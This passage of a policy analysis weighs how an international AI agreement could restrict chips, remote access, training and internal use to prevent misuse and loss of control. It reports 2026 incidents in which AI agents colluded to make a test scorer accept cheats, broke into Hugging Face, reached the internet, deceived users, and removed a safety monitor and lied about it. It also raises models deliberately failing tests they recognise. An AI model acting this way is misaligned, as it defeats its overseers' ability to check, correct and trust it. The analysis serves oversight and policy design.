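A release clause fails if one capable developer stays outside it. A state outside the agreement can also undermine limits on chips and training, though more slowly, because it can keep working while the members hold back. It may catch up, as the follower in Gan's model does within a year. A company from a member state could also open a subsidiary in a non-member state and train what its own government forbids, and the host would gain the investment and perhaps the model.

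How serious this is depends on who has joined. If the United States and China are both members, the non-parties mostly have few chips and no frontier developer, and hosting is the main danger. If the members are the United States and its allies, the most important non-party is China, which has frontier developers and a chip industry. American export controls already treat China as an outsider, so they provide most of the evidence on how well denial works, and that evidence concerns the hardest case.

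### Why drafters turn to hardware

A chip factory is extremely hard to copy, unlike a file or a published method. The chip supply chain also depends on unusually few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to notes on a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Those plants depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes.

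The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. *How to Catch a GPU* lists three producers: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. TSMC also dominates the next step, which joins the processor and memory in one package.

To deny chips to outsiders, an agreement therefore needs the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States more than it needs many signatories. If South Korea stayed out, two of the three HBM makers could supply anyone. Including Taiwan would be difficult because few governments recognise it as a state and China would object to its signature. There is a precedent for working around this, since IAEA inspectors check Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States, although Taiwan isn't a member of the agency.

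According to the treaty notes, inspectors could also tell AI chips from phone chips made by the same processes, because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. The monitoring therefore need not burden the rest of the electronics industry much.

### Chips, machines and rented time

Parties to an agreement can withhold finished chips, chipmaking equipment, or remote access to chips from countries outside it. These differ in how quickly they help a non-party and how easily a non-party can get round a ban.

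| | Finished chips | Chip-making equipment | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from sale to useful computing | Weeks or months | Years | Hours |
| Benefit after sales stop | A few years, until the chips age | Many years of new chips | None |
| Sellers | Few designers, many resellers and server makers | One for EUV machines | Many cloud companies in many countries |
| Ease of evasion | Fairly easy, since chips can change hands after export | Hard, since the machines are few, huge and need the maker's engineers | Easy to disguise the customer, though no hardware moves |

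A ban on chipmaking equipment has little effect in its first year but a large effect after five. The treaty notes therefore recommend stricter rules on equipment than on chips. A particular concern in the notes is that a country could join, build a chip industry with the members' help, and then withdraw.

Remote access is the easiest of the three to take back. The operator can cut off a customer the same day, but nobody can recall a chip that has reached another country. However, many more companies have to apply a rule on access, and they have to identify the real customer, who may be hiding behind a subsidiary or a broker.

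### The American rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has now tried to regulate finished chips and remote access to them in a single rule. Its earlier controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but seemed to let them rent time on the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, as companies built data centres there to serve China.

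BIS released a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a foreign data centre that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials decide applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

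"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed the threshold, according to National Law Review. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750. Treaty drafters could use TPP too. An H100 works half as fast on 16-bit numbers and so has the same TPP, which avoids much of the precision problem with plain FLOP.

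The threshold counts the computing power that restricted companies receive, not the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 chips needs no licence under this test if it rents only 700 of them to Chinese companies. By the conversion used earlier, 750 H100s would take about five months to do 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to do 10^26. The threshold therefore blocks frontier training and leaves room for ordinary business. It would be far too loose for an agreement with a 10^24 cap, which the same chips could reach in about 15 days.

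The obvious way to avoid the threshold is to split the rental between sites, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are data centers that share workloads as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. A company might still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. If it could combine them in one run, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about five and a half months. The definition might cover that run, but only somebody who saw all ten customer lists would notice it.

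BIS makes the chip seller responsible for much of the checking. The seller must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide these, the seller must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule also covers intermediaries who train or provide models for restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such companies after receiving the chips.

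Because of smuggling, BIS also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Companies with American parents are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now also need a licence, unless they go to pre-approved entities. BIS also gave foreign foundries fewer ways to treat a chip they make for an outside designer as uncontrolled.

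The new rule formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide. BIS never enforced the earlier rule, which would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

Some of the gaps come from the limits of export law. Chips in a data centre inside the United States have not left the country, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them there. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for the whole rule. To avoid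 this problem, each member of an agreement would have to pass a law on computing services that covers data centres both at home and abroad.

Washington has also been loosening its control on chip sales to China while tightening its control on chip rentals. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that in January 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales of chips such as the H200 to China, subject to testing in the United States and proof of enough domestic supply. A Chinese company could in principle buy an H200 under licence, while an unlicensed data centre in Malaysia could not rent it a thousand. For an agreement this is backwards, because its members could still switch off the rented chips but not the ones sold.

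### Smuggling and China's own chips

Renting computing power overseas seems to matter much more than smuggling chips. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from overseas rentals by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). This is one think tank's forecast, and smuggling is hard to measure. The rule may also push some renters to buy smuggled chips.

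Gaps in ownership records could hide a lot of smuggling. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. Most of these owners are probably legitimate, but 3% of their chips would be about 100,000, roughly the number Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train Astra.

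Enforcement depends on governments that sometimes have reasons to ignore violations. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had "turned a blind eye" to smuggling. Host countries can supply information that Washington lacks. Malaysia's trade minister, for example, has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

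China's own chip production is the larger long-term gap in the controls, and its most visible constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The United States added controls on HBM and chip-making equipment in December 2024, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. Almost two years later, no Chinese manufacturer could make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese maker of ordinary memory, reportedly had an HBM product in early trial production, but it has no EUV lithography machines. Huawei ships AI chips with HBM of its own design but doesn't say who makes it.

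Chinese companies also get advanced HBM from the three foreign producers through grey-market channels, according to Reuters reporting relayed by CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). Because of the shortage, Chinese chipmakers raised prices by 20% to 50% within two months in the summer of 2026. So the control on HBM has made Chinese chips scarcer and more expensive but has not stopped production.

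DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026). In 2025 Huawei announced that this series would run at 10^15 FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, half the speed of an H100. At that speed the site would match about 80,000 H100s and could do 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. This probably overstates the site's value for training, because DeepSeek wants the chips for running models and Chinese frontier developers still largely rely on Nvidia for training.

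Huawei plans to release a faster chip early in 2027 and to roughly double computing power with each generation. It also estimates that its AI chips outsell Nvidia's in China, a claim that nobody has independently verified, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports for now because it cannot meet demand at home, so other countries outside the agreement have no substitute for American chips, though denying them those chips will gradually create one. The day after BIS issued the rule, shares in SMIC, China's main chip foundry, rose as much as 9% because investors expected more demand for Chinese chips.

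Hardware controls can preserve members' lead over China for some years, but probably not for decades. If China joined the agreement, the same controls would be much stronger, because no other country likely to stay outside it is close to making frontier AI chips.

### What treaty drafts offer outsiders

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Three would control exports of AI chips, two would control exports of chip-making equipment, and only one would restrict non-parties' access to cloud computing. Cloud rentals are the least covered of these routes, although IFP expected them to matter far more than smuggling.

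The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would bar members from selling chips or equipment to non-parties, while chip sales between members would normally be approved. Non-parties could still rent chips in member states, where the treaty's inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden work. The notes allow for tougher measures if necessary, such as banning non-parties from renting chips or from using members' models through programming interfaces. If members couldn't prevent smuggling, they could stop making AI chips altogether, but then they too would lose the benefits of new chips.

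Renting supervised computing power to outsiders suits an agreement that aims to prevent dangerous training, because it gives them a reason not to build their own data centres and keeps the chips where inspectors can see them. It works less well if the members want to deny a rival the economic or military benefits of computing, because inspectors would have to let ordinary commercial jobs run.

The draft's main reward for joining is the ability to make and own AI chips "without a protective response from other states". This is partly a threat, since it implies that non-parties with their own chips would face such a response. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, but it offered more to countries that joined. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in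 1991 and India in 1992. An AI agreement could similarly offer new members a guaranteed supply of chips, cheap computing for hospitals and universities, or a vote on the limits.

States outside the leading group have reason to ask for such terms. The Tribune reports that India has argued AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capability. Denying AI capability to countries outside an agreement deliberately freezes that gap, at least for them. An agreement could answer India's objection only by letting members with little hardware grow towards the common limit.

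The American rule also has direct costs. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021, and two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry lost nearly a fifth of their market value the day after the rule was announced, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* (2026). Singapore opened talks with Washington to keep access for legitimate companies. Under the rule, Malaysian-owned data centres in Malaysia need a licence that American-owned ones there do not. An agreement should base such exemptions on inspection rather than the owner's nationality, or local companies will have good reason to lobby against joining.

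China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The charge of long-arm jurisdiction would be weaker against an agreement that Malaysia and the others had signed. China would still object to chip controls in general, and that objection is an obstacle to any deal between Washington and Beijing.

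### What crosses the border without hardware

A country outside the agreement that obtains a finished model's weights doesn't need a factory or a training run. It can download an open model that trails the frontier by some months, or steal a closed one. The 2025 Diffusion Rule included an export control on the weights of advanced closed models, but BIS deleted that control in November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. An agreement with this aim would need to restore the control. It would also need the weights secured to RAND's security level 4 or 5 (SL4 or SL5), because the likely thief is a state.

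A country outside the agreement that has copied a model's weights is still limited by how many chips it has. If running one instance of a one-terabyte model takes 13 H100s, 750 H100s can run about 57 instances. That is enough to design a weapon or plan a break-in, but not to serve a country's businesses or run thousands of automated researchers. Chip controls therefore do more against large-scale uses of AI than against harms that need only one good answer.

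Training methods spread through papers, open code and people who change jobs. Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, a country outside the agreement that kept up with the methods could in two years match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models with a 15-day run on 750 rented H100s, without crossing the American threshold. Members could lower the threshold each year or keep their methods secret. Secrecy would slow outsiders more, but would also make it harder for independent researchers to check the members' models.

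Distillation requires only a customer account, and each purchase of answers may look like ordinary use. ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag would roughly double without close access to American work, which suggests how much copying of all kinds can contribute. Developers can look for customers who buy answers in bulk, but a determined buyer can spread its purchases over many accounts. Members could hinder distillation more by closing their services to non-parties, but this would also cut off ordinary users in countries they hope will join.

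## Preventing loss of human control

Criminals and outside states have to obtain a model before they can use it, but its developer has it from the first day of training and can lose control of it before anyone else gets access.

### How control could fail inside a developer

The chain of events begins with a training run that produces a very capable model. Before any release, the developer's staff use the model themselves, which is called *internal deployment*. They give it tools, such as access to the company's code and sometimes to the internet, and supervise it loosely because checking every step would use up the time it saves. They may also use it to help develop its successors. At some point the model does something its operators did not want and cannot reverse, such as copying itself to computers they don't control or building a hidden flaw into the next model.

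Caps on training, limits on a model's measured abilities and restrictions on research all apply to developing a model. Neither these measures nor rules on release or sales cover a developer's internal use of the model, so an agreement can regulate that use only by placing duties on the developer. Once the model is helping to develop its successors, much of the computation is inference, which caps on training do not cover. Good security for the model's weights may prevent it from copying itself out of the developer's systems, as well as protecting against theft.

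Little would help once humans had lost control. Barnett cites a RAND report on stopping a model that can acquire computers and resist being shut down. Its options included a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics on the ground, and an attempt to shut down the internet's infrastructure. He doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres have shielding.

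### What developers' own agents did in 2026

None of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 reached the last link, but several went part of the way. The best documented is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board and worked together for days on ways to make the test's scoring system accept cheats. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarised the findings under the same title.

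A loss of control can therefore start with something as minor as cheating on a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

The table sets the main incidents against a rule on releasing models and a duty on developers.

| Incident | Stage | Would a release rule have applied? | Would a developer duty have applied? |
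|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Evaluation by the developer | No | Yes, a duty to contain and monitor tests |
| Claude models gain access to real systems in three incidents, disclosed 30 July | Evaluation in another company's test environment | No | Only if the duty covered contractors |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions online, disclosed 4 August | Evaluation by Britain's AISI | No | No, the tester was a government body |
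| OpenAI research model reaches the internet, 20 September | Training | No | Yes, a duty to contain and monitor training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra deceives users and exceeds its instructions, late September | Tests before release | Yes | Yes, a duty to test before deployment |

A release rule would have applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved voluntarily. Even then, it would have addressed only part of the risk, because OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for future versions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

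The second and third incidents happened in tests run by outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models had no cyber safeguards because the testers wanted to measure their full abilities. In the AISI's test, the model also had internet access by design. Many proposals would make such tests compulsory, which would create more chances for accidents. An agreement that requires them should therefore set containment standards for the testers too, including government ones.

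### Stopping the training run

A trained model is very hard to contain or verifiably delete, so Barnett argues for acting before the model exists, when inspectors need to watch only the large clusters.

His category of "catastrophically dangerous" models includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such models, and models that somebody could modify to do either. He expects developers to be especially tempted to build models that automate AI research, because their danger is less apparent. To stop every model in this category, a cap has to be well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous by itself.

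A cap would have affected the 2026 incidents only if states had adopted it early enough to stop the models from being built. Evaluations run on models that already exist, so a cap agreed in June would not have prevented the July incident. But the model in the September incident was still in training, so a tight limit on further training, such as the 10^23 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would probably have stopped that run.

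Barnett would let people keep using existing models because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous, which is the most vulnerable premise in his plan. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into its products and that AI makes its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe twice as fast. If that already counts as substantial help in building more dangerous systems, then by Barnett's own argument, inference should be monitored now, and a cap on training alone comes too late.

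He concedes that nobody knows where the line between safe and dangerous models is. He proposes acting early, which would ban many models that would have turned out harmless. Such a ban is easier to justify for loss of control than for most misuse, because the harm from allowing a dangerous model may be permanent.

### Pausing when official evaluators object

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold only if their models, information security and governance are audited. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. This would let harmless models through, and people with no stake in the next release would decide whether to pause development. Scholefield and colleagues also think much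 of the scheme could start immediately.

The reviewed proposals start oversight at very different thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days, so the lowest threshold would cover many university projects. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models.

Evaluators may not recognise an unacceptable risk. Small changes to a test's wording can considerably alter a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. The AISI has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Anthropic audited its models before release but admits that these audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. It has since added tests aimed at that behaviour.

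Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless in practice. This reasoning works for biology quizzes but is less reassuring for loss of control, because a model that recognises a test might fail it deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become better at recognising tests.

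A conditional treaty has to specify what happens when the evidence about safety is unclear. Miotti and Wasil's proposed compute-cap treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would require developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Few developers could do that with today's tests, so a conditional treaty with this requirement would be close to a ban. If the institutes had to prove danger, training would usually continue. The choice between these rules probably matters more than the institutes' formal powers.

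The companies' pauses in 2026 show that training can stop quickly. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But each company decided for itself when to resume. Within weeks of OpenAI's first pause, a model in training reached the internet and OpenAI had to stop again. An outside institute might have kept the first pause going longer, though it might also have missed the gap that let the model reach the internet.

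### Safety cases and other duties on developers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Nuclear power stations and aircraft makers already write them. In AI, people have mostly discussed safety cases for deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), for example, describes an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. A safety case made only at deployment would come too late for a model that causes harm during training.

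OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves the requirement forward. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A Chinese business report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

- The training team argues that its measures for training the model to behave, isolating it and monitoring it are sufficient.
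- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws, and the training team has to reply.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and the company keeps records of what the agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

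A duty like this can cover training, testing and internal use, and it doesn't become outdated as methods improve. There is some evidence that the monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September incident, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

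Both results come from OpenAI, and the replay is weaker evidence because the company already knew what it was looking for. The September case was a real detection, but it also shows that containment failed only weeks after OpenAI had strengthened its research environments. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Its formal compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only "in some cases".

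OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation. Engineers understand why an aircraft wing breaks, but nobody can fully explain why a model misbehaves. METR therefore wants independent investigators to trace serious misbehaviour to its cause, such as a training run that rewarded it, The Decoder reports. They would need deep access to the company and perhaps months of work, so the six-day visit to OpenAI could not have been enough.

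A treaty also has to specify which developers owe these duties. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that regulation should depend on the characteristics of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research, rather than those of a single model. This suits loss of control well because a company that meets the test owes the duties for everything it does, including experiments on models that never reach customers. A small firm owes nothing, even if it fine-tunes a large open model. The spending test is harder to apply between states because military laboratories don't publish their accounts. Parties would probably have to name the covered organisations in an annex and let each other propose additions.

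Other governments would also struggle to judge whether a safety case is honest. They could check the parts that leave records or that an inspector can test. For example, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, OpenAI says it can stop any research job's model from producing more output within 35 seconds, and that a failure of the stopping system blocks all requests. An inspector could pick a job at random, order a stop and time it. But the inspector would learn little about whether anyone would give that order when a rival was about to launch.

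### Limiting how well a model predicts

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer, in a passage that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes. Two months later he suggested a way to set a limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers measure progress by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

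log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it can be converted to a typical probability for the correct token, specifically the geometric mean. The table shows OpenAI's figures, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

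| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Pachocki wants developers to commit not to pass common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He did not name a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A later OpenAI post proposes successive limits, with the first check focused on how well people can monitor a model, according to an AI-assisted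 summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

A perplexity limit appeals to drafters because better training methods lower a model's perplexity even when its compute stays the same, so the limit wouldn't lose force as quickly as a FLOP cap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which a METR employee similarly said that the metric was much better than compute alone because so much progress now comes from efficiency. Developers can also measure perplexity during a training run and stop before it reaches the limit.

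But perplexity measures only the results of pre-training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same score, although they were released nearly three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's score would hardly have affected what OpenAI built in that time, because most of its progress came from reasoning and other training after pre-training. The incidents involved models acting as agents, and much of that skill comes from later training, so a perplexity limit could miss a good part of the danger.

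Pachocki lists this weakness, along with others quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Companies use different test texts, and a lower score doesn't correspond to any particular task. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

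OpenAI's test text comes from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, so other parties couldn't use it. An agreement would need a shared text that no developer had seen. Unlike on most tests, a company subject to a limit would gain by scoring badly, and it could do so simply by adding errors to the probabilities its model reports. Inspectors would therefore have to run the real model themselves, or at least confirm that the tested model was the one in use.

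### Restricting research

A restriction on research would forbid work on better training methods, whatever computers it uses, so that a compute cap stays effective for longer. Barnett would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general and methods for training across scattered sites, but not narrow and safe uses.

He sees one practical advantage. Few people can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme might attract attention. But researchers can move to states that don't cooperate, and a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will also keep them out of its classified laboratories. Governments would have to prove that they have no secret programme, which is difficult even for an honest one.

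The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme for years after joining. A ban on AI research could also be broken in secret, and it would have an extra problem, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to understand and easier to improve.

A research restriction would not have directly applied to any of the 2026 incidents. It belongs in an agreement mainly to support a cap that must last for years, and an agreement that only sets duties for developers does not need one.

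### When models do much of the research

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying in September that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Partial automation is well under way. OpenAI says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, though it attributes the steep improvement in its perplexity scores during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. Pachocki warns that AI could bring a rush of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes a July letter in which employees of frontier companies warned that progress might outpace people's ability to understand or control it, and that the world lacked the tools to slow it deliberately.

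Once models do most AI research, the work moves from training runs to inference. Barnett describes two ways inspectors could monitor inference: looking for prohibited work, such as AI research, or checking that chips run only approved models. Checking for approved models protects against a model that is dangerous whatever it does. It doesn't help if an approved model is doing the research, and inspectors then have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming in the same data centre.

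The amount of computation won't reveal the work. If one copy of a one-terabyte model served 20 agents at once, 60 copies could run as many agents as took part in the July incident. At 13 H100s per copy, they would need 780 chips, less than 1% of a data centre with 100,000. By contrast, a large training run occupies most of such a site for weeks.

An agreement therefore has to regulate internal use through the developer. It could require a company to notify its government before staff first use a new frontier model, and to keep the model out of AI research for a set period while others test it. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain only about two months. The requirements a company must meet during the wait may be more valuable, such as showing that its monitors can catch the model misbehaving.

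The agreement could also forbid models from changing the systems that monitor them, or the tests their successors must pass, without a person's approval. This would directly address behavior that OpenAI reported in October, when it said a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. Companies could probably accept the rule because it would slow them down very little. Outsiders would find it hard to check compliance because the evidence is in the companies' private code and logs.

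Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, along with protection for whistleblowers. Employees are likely to notice a breach of internal rules before any inspector does. A treaty should protect employees who report to the other parties' inspectors as well as those who report to their own government, though security agencies on both sides would resist this.

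## Choosing between what can be checked and what matters

Other governments can see a country's chips and data centres fairly well, but they can infer little about danger from the size of a building. A satellite photo won't show, for example, whether an agent inside has just deleted a safety monitor. Governments could infer much more from what a model can do, how staff use it before release and what researchers have discovered, but companies can hide all of that.

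The table orders the candidate objects by *verifiability*, which is how reliably one party can check that another is following a rule. The ordering assumes that the other party is a state that wants to cheat. *Risk relevance* is how closely changes in the object track changes in the danger, in this case misuse or loss of control.

| Regulated object | Verifiability | Risk relevance |
|---|---|---|
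| Open release of weights | Very high, since anyone can find the file | High for misuse |
| Chip-making equipment | High, since the machines are few and huge | Low, since years pass between a machine and a model |
| Data centres above about 10 megawatts | High, since satellites can find most of them | Low, since the same site can train a model or serve customers |
| Chips | Fairly high for new ones, lower for those already sold | Low to medium |
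| Training runs | Medium with inspectors on site, low without | Medium |
| Measured abilities | Low, since inspectors need the right model and an honest test | High |
| Internal use | Low, since the evidence is in private logs | High for loss of control |
| Research | Very low | Medium, since a discovery does no harm until somebody trains a model with it |

Chips are harder to check than buildings because they can be smuggled. Training runs are harder still, because inspectors can count every chip without learning what the chips are computing. Inspectors can test a model's abilities in one session if they have the right model, but a rule on internal use requires daily monitoring. Research is the hardest to check because it can be done on a few chips and spread by conversation. Scher describes his study of how to verify limits on research as early work.

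Open release is the exception to the trade-off, since it matters a great deal and nobody can hide it. Private weights would be near the bottom of the table, because inspecting their storage is itself a security risk. The order also depends on the agreement's aim. If members want to keep capability from non-parties, chips and equipment are highly relevant to the risk, because a shortage of chips holds non-parties back. The trade-off is therefore mild for that aim and most severe when the aim is to prevent loss of control.

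### What a satellite can find

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, divides the enforcement of a compute limit into three jobs. Inspectors must prevent prohibited uses of monitored chips, bring new chips under monitoring, and find any chips that a party has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as a limit gets stricter.

Satellites identify data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits on about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One hundred H100-equivalents fit into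 a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and can't be identified from the outside.

The claim that detection drops sharply below 10 megawatts rests on one open analysis. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses show that small sites are hard to find, but they are too few to establish the size at which detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may find smaller sites than researchers can.

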